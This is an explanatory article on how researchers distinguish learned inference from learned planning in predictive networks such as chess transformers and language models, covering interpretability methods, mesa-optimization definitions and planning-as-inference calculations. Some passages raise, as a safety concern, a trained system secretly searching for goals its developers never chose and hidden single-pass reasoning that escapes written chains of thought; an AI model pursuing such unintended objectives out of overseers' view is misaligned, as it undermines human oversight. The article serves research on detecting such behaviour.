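# Telling learned inference apart from learned planning inside predictive models

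## Predictors, policies and the tools for looking inside them

A predictive model is a neural network that learns from a large body of examples to assign probabilities to what comes next, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a chess game. Given a chess position, it assigns a probability to every legal move, and the most probable move is often the best one. The network may have arrived at that move in any of three ways, and its output looks the same in each case. It may have recognised a familiar pattern, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. It may have inferred something the input leaves unstated, such as what the player to move has been trying to achieve. Or it may have compared continuations several moves ahead and chosen one that leads to a good position.

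Inference means estimating hidden facts, while planning means forming possible courses of action and choosing between them by their outcomes. A network can learn to do either in training, because nobody writes its internal steps by hand. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* whether networks learn algorithms of this sort or rely on many rules of thumb, and suggested that the answer would help people anticipate what future networks can do. The answer also matters for safety, because a system that selects actions for their results might aim for results its developers never chose.

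### Forecasts that double as choices

A predictor is a model trained to assign probabilities to data. A policy is a function from a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. One network can be both. For example, a network trained to predict chess moves outputs a probability for each move in a position, and a program can use the same probabilities to choose its own moves. If the network gives a rook move a probability of 0.6, it is predicting that the player will probably make that move, but a program using the network as a policy would play the move itself, either every time or six times in ten.

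Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, spell out the conversion. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess, had the engine Stockfish 16 evaluate the positions, and trained networks on different parts of the result:

- One version predicts Stockfish's preferred move. Training lowers the quantity −log P(a|s), where s is the position and a is Stockfish's move, so a low probability on that move costs a lot. The policy plays whichever move has the highest P(a|s).
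- Another predicts the win percentage that Stockfish would give to a particular move. A short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected percentage.
- The remaining version predicts the win percentage of a position. The program runs it on every position one move away and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.

The largest network that predicts the value of moves, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which is grandmaster level, without explicitly searching through future moves. In both value-based versions, though, ordinary code around the network compares moves, using a loop over legal moves that is visible in the source file. The move-predicting version is the hard case because the network takes in a position and outputs a move directly, so any comparing has to happen among its own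 activations.

A predictor's forecasts depend on whose moves it learned from. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trains the same basic architecture for two purposes. Its Maia-3 models learned from people's online games, with both players' ratings as part of the input, and the largest correctly predicts the human's move 57.1% of the time. Predicting weak players well means predicting their blunders, so the most likely move can differ from the best one. Maia-3 also receives earlier positions from the game, which could let it infer a lot about the player, because people form plans and reveal weaknesses that the current board does not show.

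The other use was in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, where the new architecture added more than 100 points of playing strength. Leela's network learns from games that the engine plays against itself with the help of a search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network's move probabilities are trained to match the share of search visits each move received. The network therefore predicts which moves a search would favour. This training target is compatible with either some searching inside the network or amortised computation, which is a learned direct mapping from positions to answers that would otherwise have to be worked out afresh each time.

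Language models are also both predictors and policies. A model's probabilities for the next word forecast how a text continues. When a chat program draws a word from those probabilities and appends it to the text, it uses the forecast to choose an action, and the model bases its next forecast on the extended text.

### What happens in a forward pass

The chess networks above and today's large language models are transformers, which work on tokens. In text, tokens are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In Leela and Maia-3, each of the 64 squares is a token. The network turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

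Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running activations at a position the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and the layers' outputs so far. Each layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Most layers combine attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A position in a language model can draw only on itself and earlier positions, while every square in the chess networks can draw on every other.

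An output step converts the final activations into a score for each possible token or move, then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A chess network needs one pass per move, whereas a language model runs a new pass for every token it adds. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another within a pass.

### Planning inside the pass and planning on the page

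A language model can get around that cap by writing out intermediate steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. Each written step becomes input to the next pass, so the chain can contain many more sequential steps than the network has layers. Any options the model weighs in the chain appear as text.

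Planning inside the pass leaves no such text, and it is the kind at issue in the chess question. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call it latent planning when it occurs in a language model. Latent planning can stretch over several passes, because attention gives later positions access to activations at earlier ones. For example, a model could select the last word of a line at the start, and that choice could shape all the words in between without the model ever writing down the plan.

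*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable intermediate step, such as written reasoning. Any longer computation has to include such a step. A network's design can change this limit. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains that a looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers more than once, which gives the small model Nanbeige4.2-3B 44 layers' worth of processing from 22 layers. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops too, though OpenAI has not confirmed it.

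Models' measured ability without written reasoning was modest until recently. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to externalised reasoning, not to more reasoning in a single pass. This ability is usually measured as the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was three minutes, with a range from under one minute to about an hour. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is uncertain because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, which left little data for fitting a curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed a score of zero on them. Without these, the best fit for short-answer tasks was two and a half hours.

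Subramani tested Astra on questions that take several dependent steps. One leads from sake to the grain it is made from, then from the grain's first three letters to a physicist's first name, and finally to the physicist's surname. Astra had to answer immediately with a single word and was correct in all 20 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never was. Astra was less reliable on longer chains. It always solved a puzzle that starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor, and asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. When the puzzle started from Einstein's birthplace and reached Belgrade by way of the Danube, Astra succeeded 20% of the time. None of the steps in these puzzles requires weighing one option against another, so the results are evidence only that a single pass has room for planning.

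### Tools that read activations

Lincroft and colleagues divide the methods for studying a network's internals into those that read its activations and those that change them. The basic tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier trained to recover some fact from an activation vector h. It multiplies h by a table of learned weights W, adds constants b and converts the resulting scores into probabilities, which is written softmax(Wh + b). High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is easy to extract from h, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

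A probe may also have merely learned what is common in the data, and controls help check for this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, and the probes did about as well as a baseline that uses only token frequencies. When probes do much better than this baseline on rhyming verse, the extra accuracy needs an explanation specific to verse.

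The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output step to a middle layer to get a provisional answer, the one the network would produce if processing stopped there. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying the lens to the layer 20 activation at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Sandmann and colleagues adapted the method to Leela, where it gives a provisional chess move at each layer. But later layers may overwrite a provisional answer, and information that matters greatly to those layers may never look like an answer. The method fails outright on some language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports implausible readings from BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and trains a small translator for each layer to correct for differences in how layers encode the same thing.

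### Tools that change activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Suppose that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum sentence but takes one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to change it. Jenner and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, from a slightly altered chess position into the original, so a worse answer means that the activation held something the network needed. Either way, a patch can reveal only the effects of what differs between the two inputs, and if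 they differ in too many respects, it can't isolate any particular difference.

Probing and patching can give different results. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui used probes to read information about a coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, but patching those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme.

Researchers often report the size of an effect in log-odds. If an outcome has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. One patch in Jenner and colleagues' work lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size multiplies the odds by about 0.15, which reduces a probability of 50% to 13%, 90% to 58%, and 99% to 94%. A confident network can therefore still play the same move after a large fall in log-odds.

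Ablation removes a part of the network's activity instead of replacing it with a meaningful alternative. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several methods, including setting the part to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. The last of these is the same as patching. If performance drops, the output depended on the part. However, zeroing can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, and some of the drop may then come from that unusual state. The absence of a drop is also hard to interpret, since another component may do the same job.

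In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations, or scale a feature up or down, and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Success shows that the intervention can change the output. It is weaker evidence about how the network normally works, because a strong enough intervention may act through a mechanism the network doesn't otherwise use. Comparison with random interventions rules out the simplest version of this problem, in which any change of that size would have the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen improved the models' answers by multiplying selected features by five, while doing the same to random features did not improve them.

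The features in that experiment came from transcoders, the most elaborate of these tools. The activity inside an MLP tends to mix many concepts. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input using a long list of features. Nearly all the features are zero at any moment, and each should ideally respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. They can then draw a feature circuit, a graph that runs from the input through the features to the output, with a number on each arrow showing how strongly one feature directly raises the next. Ma and Rui estimate that training the transcoders takes about as much compute as a second training run.

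The arrows are exact only while the attention patterns stay fixed, so the graph leaves out why the heads attended where they did. The labels also depend on human judgement. For the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for one Qwen model contains a feature for *accountant* that helps select the article "an". The model had the noun available before it produced the article, and used it. The graph can help show whether *accountant* competed with another noun only if it also contains features for the rival nouns.

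## What would count as inference and what would count as planning

In the accountant example, a Qwen model chose an article based on the noun that would follow, which it had not yet written. Whether that counts as planning depends on the definition. Some researchers define planning or optimization by the steps a network carries out, some by what its internal representations cause, and some by how its behaviour would change if its actions had different effects. These definitions mostly give the same result for a conventional chess engine, but often give different results for networks that learned their methods in training.

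### Searching for an option that scores well

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. An optimizer searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents internally.

Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but nothing inside the cap compares ways of holding water. A person did that by searching through possible designs for one that would work. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier need not optimize anything when it labels a picture.

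A trained model that runs such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it searches by is its mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Every system has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because the observer can always score whatever the system does as 1 and anything else as 0. Having one is therefore no evidence that a system runs a search.

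TreeQN, a reinforcement learning network, meets the definition because its designers built a tree search into it. The network searches over internal representations of future states to estimate an action's value. It is much harder to establish whether training has produced something similar in a network with no built-in search.

The definition requires an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, so a system that steers competently towards a result without doing so does not qualify. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The definition puts much less restriction on what the system searches through, so a network that searched for the best explanation of a blurry photograph would arguably count as an optimizer, although it would be doing inference.

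### Plans, and the words that lead up to them

Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning assumed an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action leads to. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns such a model and runs a tree search on it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a network without this component could plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so they needed a broader definition. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences (by any method), and is influenced by them when it acts.

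Each condition needs its own evidence. Bush and colleagues train probes to find representations of future actions or their effects. They then track these representations as the network computes, looking for signs that it avoids or improves bad plans. Finally, they alter the plan inside the network and check whether its behaviour changes to match. None of this requires an explicit objective or complete rival plans. For example, a network could form a single route, predict that a wall blocks it, and change the blocked part.

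Several studies of language models had relied on weaker evidence, that a model's future text can be read from its activations. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is not enough. They give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on by adding two at each step. Its future text can be read from its activations even though it has no plan. If researchers erased every trace of the coming 10 just after the model printed 4, it could still print 6 and then 8, since neither depends on the 10.

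Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two causal conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word, with at least one other token in between. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that fit that later word. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent *Austin* when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But the model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next, so the backward condition probably fails. The accountant example can satisfy both, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun.

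Neither condition requires the model to compare *accountant* with another noun. A model that retrieves one word and chooses the article to match it meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, even though it has not compared possible actions by their outcomes.

### Responding when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Applying this definition does not depend on finding a particular algorithm inside the system. A rock can be the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

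Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but because of ice it reaches the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the cheese were on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities would swap, and a mouse that had learned of the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese were still on the right 90% of the time but the ice made the mouse slip three times in four. A mouse that merely had a habit of turning right would do equally well at first, but would keep turning right after either change.

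The system must have a way to learn about the change. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally isn't, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt.

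A frozen network may still respond to a change if it receives information about the change through its input, but the response need not involve planning. For example, a mouse with a memorised table of the right direction for every combination of cheese and ice would adapt perfectly without predicting anything when choosing.

### Answers worked out afresh and answers learned in advance

The memorised table is an extreme case of amortised computation. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts amortised optimization with direct optimization, which works out each answer afresh. Suppose S(z, x) is the score of a candidate answer z to a problem x. A direct optimizer solves

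z*(x) = argmax over z of S(z, x)

separately for every x. Amortised optimization instead adjusts the weights φ of a function f until f(x; φ) is close to a good answer on many training examples. A new problem then costs only one evaluation of f.

In chess, a tree-search program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power to play very well, while an amortised player has to learn from millions of games. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses learned networks to suggest promising moves and evaluate positions, which makes its tree search far more efficient. In Millidge's terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether training an amortised function can produce a direct optimizer inside it. He thought that a fixed number of layers and a lack of recurrence made a powerful one hard to build within a forward pass, though looped transformers relax the limit on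 recurrence.

Inference and planning can each be direct or amortised. Millidge's mathematical example of direct optimisation is an inference problem, in which an algorithm adjusts a probability distribution until it best explains a particular piece of data. A doctor making a diagnosis may similarly list several illnesses and pick the one that best accounts for the symptoms. This is a search over explanations, judged by how well they fit the evidence. When the doctor chooses a treatment, the candidates are actions, judged by how the patient is likely to fare. An experienced doctor may do either task by recognition, without searching. Inference and planning can also use the same mathematics, so we can't always tell from the form of a calculation which one a network is doing.

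Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, instead divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each, and output one of them. A bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. A control process gets one path through the world, and every action along it affects the result. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which might track its target with a simple model and compute its steering from a formula. Such a missile uses a model to pursue a result but never compares candidate paths, so Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it. That definition also excludes plants, although Demski regards them as relatively agent-like because they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

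A chess program fits both descriptions because it is a controller in the game, where it can't take back a move, and it uses a selection process to evaluate many moves before playing one. Demski later used the names mesa-search and mesa-control for selection and control that arise inside trained models. He also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, in which case it would be a mistake to expect every system to be one or the other.

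### The dispute over a network that plays bandits

A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two levers that pay out with unknown probabilities. The player has to try both levers to learn which is better, but every pull of the worse one wastes a turn. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent network on a long series of these problems, each with new payout probabilities. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next. This one received its previous action and reward as input and chose the left or right lever.

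The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on further problems. It explored both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms. It took longer to settle when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75. Training on problems whose two probabilities always added to 1 made it settle faster, because each result on one lever was then also evidence about the other.

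Wang and colleagues concluded that the original training algorithm had created a second, "full-fledged" reinforcement learning algorithm in the network's activity, one that explores, tracks values and adjusts its policy. The second algorithm also differs from the first. On a bandit task that alternated between stable and volatile periods, the network, with its weights frozen, adjusted its choices faster in the volatile periods. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 that the researchers had used to train the weights.

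Some AI safety researchers took this as a clear example of mesa-optimization that nobody had designed. Others thought it was unsurprising, because a good policy for a bandit has to depend on past rewards, just as a good policy for the video game Pong has to depend on where the ball is, and training for reward should be expected to find a good policy. They also pointed out that good performance doesn't reveal the algorithm behind it. For example, a network could explore and improve without any search by usually picking the lever that had paid best over the last ten turns and otherwise picking at random. Those who thought the networks were doing something more sophisticated replied that such a crude rule would fall short of optimal play, while these networks come close to it.

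Much of the disagreement is about what to call the policy. It could be the rule for choosing the current action, which changes as rewards come in. In that case, the frozen network adapts when the levers give different rewards, and there is a good case that it is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The policy could also be the function from the whole history of actions and rewards to the next action, which is fixed once the weights are frozen. The network then adapts no more than a thermostat does.

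Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked inside similar networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. An ideal player of this game needs to remember only the number of wins and losses on each lever. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, the expected payout after w wins and l losses is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). A lever with three wins and one loss has an expected payout of 0.67, and an untried lever has 0.5. The untried lever can still be the better choice, because the result is useful on later turns. The ideal player allows for this by computing a number called the Gittins index for each lever and choosing the lever with the higher index.

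Mikulik and colleagues learned a mapping between the network's internal states and the ideal player's, then checked whether the outputs still matched after a state had been converted. The outputs matched well when the ideal player stood in for the network but less well when the network stood in for the ideal player, probably because the networks store more than they need. In a coin-flipping task, for example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the ideal predictor the same counts but may leave the network in different states. The researchers also found that in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that mapped well onto the ideal player's, probably because a large recurrent network tends to end up in a different state after each history. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

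These results are good evidence of learned inference, since the trained network's state summarises what the rewards have revealed about the levers. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes such strategies as amortising Bayesian updates, meaning that a learned mapping replaces an explicit calculation. None of this work shows that the network imagines future pulls and compares them, and the network could simply have learned which action goes with which counts.

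The definitions therefore classify the same network differently. On Ortega and colleagues' account, it is an amortised optimizer. Demski treats bandits as a control problem, because the player actually receives every good or bad result along the way. The network may also be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but showing this would require finding a search and an explicit objective inside it.

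### Five tests

The following five tests combine the requirements of these definitions, though none of the sources contains this list: readable future, causal use, compared alternatives, working back from the end, and a separate standard of choice. A network that passes the first two tests has look-ahead if that future helps determine its present step. Learned planning also requires compared alternatives, and a mesa-optimizer needs a separate standard of choice as well.

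A network has a readable future if a probe can recover a later action or word from its present activations. The probe should work on fresh examples and do clearly better than one that sees only the raw input, a comparison Bush and colleagues make. Without this comparison, the probe might be computing the future itself rather than reading it from the network. The network fails the test if its activations add nothing to what can be predicted from the input. The even-number model can pass without planning, as can any model of a predictable process. A network can also fail even though it encodes the future, because a simple probe may miss information stored in a complicated form.

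To test causal use, researchers change the representation of the future and see whether the later behaviour changes to match. For example, if they replace one destination with another inside a maze-solving network, the network should head for the new one. It fails the test if it carries on as before, as the language models did in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment. As with any ablation or steering, a backup copy of the information can cause a false failure, and too strong an intervention can cause a false pass. Inference can also pass legitimately, because if a network has inferred that its opponent is a beginner, changing that inference may well change its next move.

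To pass the test of compared alternatives, a network must consider at least two possible courses of action, predict where each leads, and choose based on those predictions. If researchers make the predicted outcome of the preferred course worse, the network should switch to another. It may consider the courses one after another, so a network that drops a blocked route for a better one can pass. A network fails if it only computes one course, or if its choice is the same whatever it predicts. Every chess-move predictor assigns probabilities to many moves at once, but this isn't enough to pass because it doesn't show that the network compares the moves' consequences. Competing explanations can also look like compared alternatives, so researchers have to show that the alternatives are things the system could do and that it compares them by their results.

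Working back from the end means that the intended end shapes the steps before it, regardless of the order of computation. When researchers swap *accountant* for a noun that begins with a consonant, the article should change from "an" to "a". The *Austin* representation fails this test if removing it leaves "is" in place. A chess engine that only searches forward passes the test, because changing its evaluation of a final position can change its first move.

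With articles, this test could wrongly indicate planning for two reasons. The vector for *accountant* might point in a similar direction to the one for "an", so that it raises the article's score directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by strengthening the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the direct route can't explain all of the original effect. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen consider this less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the choice of "is" over "are" also depends on the number that follows.

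The last test is whether the network has a standard of choice separate from its predictions and habits. Suppose researchers find the part of a chess network that represents how good an outcome is for White, and reverse it. A network with a separate standard would start choosing moves that are bad for White across many kinds of positions, while still correctly predicting what each move leads to. A network fails the test if its preferences consist of many learned responses that researchers would have to change one by one. The test matters for inner alignment because a mesa-objective would be a standard of this kind.

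Researchers can easily mistake a value estimate for a standard that guides a network's choices. Wang and colleagues' bandit network outputs a value estimate at every step alongside its choice of lever, but the choice may not depend on the estimate. A network can represent which outcomes are good without using that information to choose, as a commentator can know which side is winning without playing. To show that a network uses a standard to choose, researchers need to change the standard and check that the choices change with it. They also need to check that the new choices are good by the new standard, because a crude intervention that makes every choice worse could look like a change of standard.

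## A small maze where planning and inference give the same answer

A long line of research describes planning as a kind of inference, although the five tests treat the two as different kinds of computation. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated a planner's future actions as hidden variables, each with a prior probability. The method assumes that the planner reaches its goal within a certain number of steps, then computes how probable each action is on that assumption. A doctor could use the same mathematics to infer an illness from its symptoms.

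*Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes two ways to plan with a single model that assigns a probability to every sequence of actions, outcomes and rewards. A decision-maker can draw possible sequences from the model and compare them, which amounts to a tree search. It can also assume that it will get a reward and infer which actions make the reward most likely. If the second way works as well as the first, it isn't obvious what it means to ask whether a network plans or infers.

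### Success as a piece of evidence

Consider a maze with a single fork. One branch reaches the exit in three steps and the other in five. Each step costs 1, so the routes have returns (total rewards) of −3 and −5. A common model of an imperfect planner is the softmax rule, which picks each route with a probability proportional to exp(return). It takes the short route with probability

e^−3 / (e^−3 + e^−5) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88.

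Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gets the same result from Bayes' rule. The derivation adds a yes-or-no variable for each step, which we can call success, and makes it true with probability exp(reward). Each step in the maze then succeeds with probability e^−1, or 0.37. Every step on the short route succeeds with probability e^−3 = 0.050, and every step on the long route with probability e^−5 = 0.0067. If both routes are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

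P(short | success) = (0.5 × e^−3) / (0.5 × e^−3 + 0.5 × e^−5) = 0.88.

The equal priors cancel and leave the softmax formula, so inference and planning match exactly. This holds for any number of routes as long as every move is deterministic. Raising the penalty per step makes the planner favor the short route more strongly. With a penalty of 2 per step, the short route gets a probability of 0.98. This probability approaches 1 as the penalty grows, so a planner that always takes the best route is a limiting case.

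Levine's algorithm works backwards from the end, computing for each square the probability that all the remaining steps succeed. The logarithms of these probabilities behave like the values in reinforcement learning, where the value of a move is its reward plus the value of the square it leads to. Researchers who found such numbers inside a network could describe them as the result of either inference or planning. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) says that inference and control can be "a dual view of the same problem".

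However, nobody has observed the success in this calculation. The doctor's patient has the symptoms, whereas the walker is still at the fork. Success also has probability exp(return) only because someone wrote the rewards into the model in that form. The derivation shows that we can write a planner's preferences as if they were evidence, but not that an ordinary inference problem has preferences in it.

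### A coin toss separates the two answers

Now suppose the walker can accept a sure return of −1 or gamble on a fair coin, which gives a return of 0 for heads and −4 for tails. The gamble's expected return is −2. A softmax over expected returns therefore assigns the sure option a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.73.

Conditioning on success favours the gamble instead. The sure option succeeds with probability e^−1 = 0.37, and the gamble with probability 0.5 × e^0 + 0.5 × e^−4 = 0.51. With equal priors, the gamble's posterior probability is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.37) = 0.58.

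The calculation also implies that if the walker gambled and succeeded, the coin landed heads with probability 0.5/0.509 = 0.98. This is a sound inference about a past gamble that we know paid off, because the gambler was probably lucky, but it is a bad basis for deciding whether to toss the coin in the first place. Levine explains that a planner of this kind in effect assumes some control over chance. It values an uncertain result at log E[exp(V)], where V is the value of the outcome and E is the average over outcomes, so one very good outcome can outweigh several likely disasters. The gamble is then worth log 0.509 = −0.68, which beats −1.

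Trained predictors can make the same mistake. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, a Decision Transformer learns to predict the actions in recorded games from the situation and the return that followed. To use it as a policy, a program sets the return to a high value and plays the predicted action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests this on a game with three actions. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles. The recorded players had chosen each action a third of the time. Among the games that returned exactly 1, a third came from a gamble whose average return is −2.5. A perfect predictor of those games would therefore take this gamble a third of the time, however much data it had, and would average −0.17. The trained network averaged −0.02, although 1.0 was possible.

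To repair the method, Levine keeps the coin fair. The repaired version looks for the policy that comes closest to the success-conditioned distribution while every chance event keeps its true probability. This turns out to mean maximising the expected return plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. If p is the probability of taking the sure option, the quantity to maximise is

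−p − 2(1 − p) + H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It equals −0.90 at p = 0.42, the answer from naive conditioning, and −1 at p = 1. Its maximum is −0.69 at p = 0.73, the softmax answer. An uncertain result now contributes its average value, E[V].

Other repairs also stop the calculation from rewarding luck. Paster and colleagues sort the recorded games into groups that carry no information about luck, then condition on a group's average return. Their network scored the full 1.0 on the gambling game and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.57 on 2048 for the ordinary version. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) infers a whole policy instead of a sequence of events, and weights each policy by exp(expected return). For a choice between always gambling and never gambling, this again gives the sure option a probability of 0.73.

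Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue in *What type of inference is planning?* that the repaired calculation is still inference, but of a distinct type. The usual types of inference all maximise the same kind of expression and differ in how they count uncertainty about actions and outcomes. Planning counts uncertainty about outcomes but not about actions. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that this is equivalent to adding a correction to ordinary inference. When nothing is random, planning gives the same answer as finding the single most probable course of events, but when outcomes are random, it matches none of the standard types.

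One of those types chooses every action in advance and so can't react to what happens. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a task in which an agent could give up some reward to make reacting to its surroundings less necessary. A fixed-sequence planner did this and earned 0.33. Their own planner didn't need to and earned 1. But their formula also has a risk setting, and at a setting of 1 it values the coin gamble at −0.68 and takes it. It chooses the sure option only when the setting is below about 0.6, and as the setting approaches zero, the formula recovers the ordinary expected return. So we can't know how something treats risk just from calling it planning inference.

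### An observer and a planner with the same map

Planning and forecasting can also give different answers when no outcome depends on chance. Suppose an observer has watched someone walk through the original maze ten times, and the walker took the long route nine times. Conditioning on what the walker did, the observer should forecast the long route next time with a probability of about 0.9. A planner with the same map and records, choosing for itself, conditions on a success that hasn't happened and takes the short route with probability 0.88.

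The difference remains if the planner starts from the same habits as the walker. With a prior of 0.1 on the short route, conditioning on success multiplies that route's odds by e^2, or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.45. If the planner uses this result as its new prior and conditions again, the probability rises to 0.86, and a third round raises it to 0.98. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in a broad class of decision problems. The observer's forecast instead gets closer to 0.9 for the long route as it sees more records of a walker with fixed habits, however wasteful those habits are.

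In the work that Brun and Sun build on, success is usually an actual event, such as a robot completing a task. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this from Levine's invented variable. A network that learns only from a robot's successful attempts still learns to predict recorded actions. People or programs outside the network choose which attempts to keep, so the network can improve with each round of practice without comparing actions itself.

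### Planning on the walker's behalf

So far the observer has only counted. A better observer might ask what the walker wants, and this requires some planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, model an observer who assumes that walkers pay a cost for each step and choose their moves by a softmax rule. The observer infers the goal with

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

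To find P(actions | goal), the observer has to work out how the walker would plan for each possible goal. To forecast the next move, the observer plans for every goal again and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

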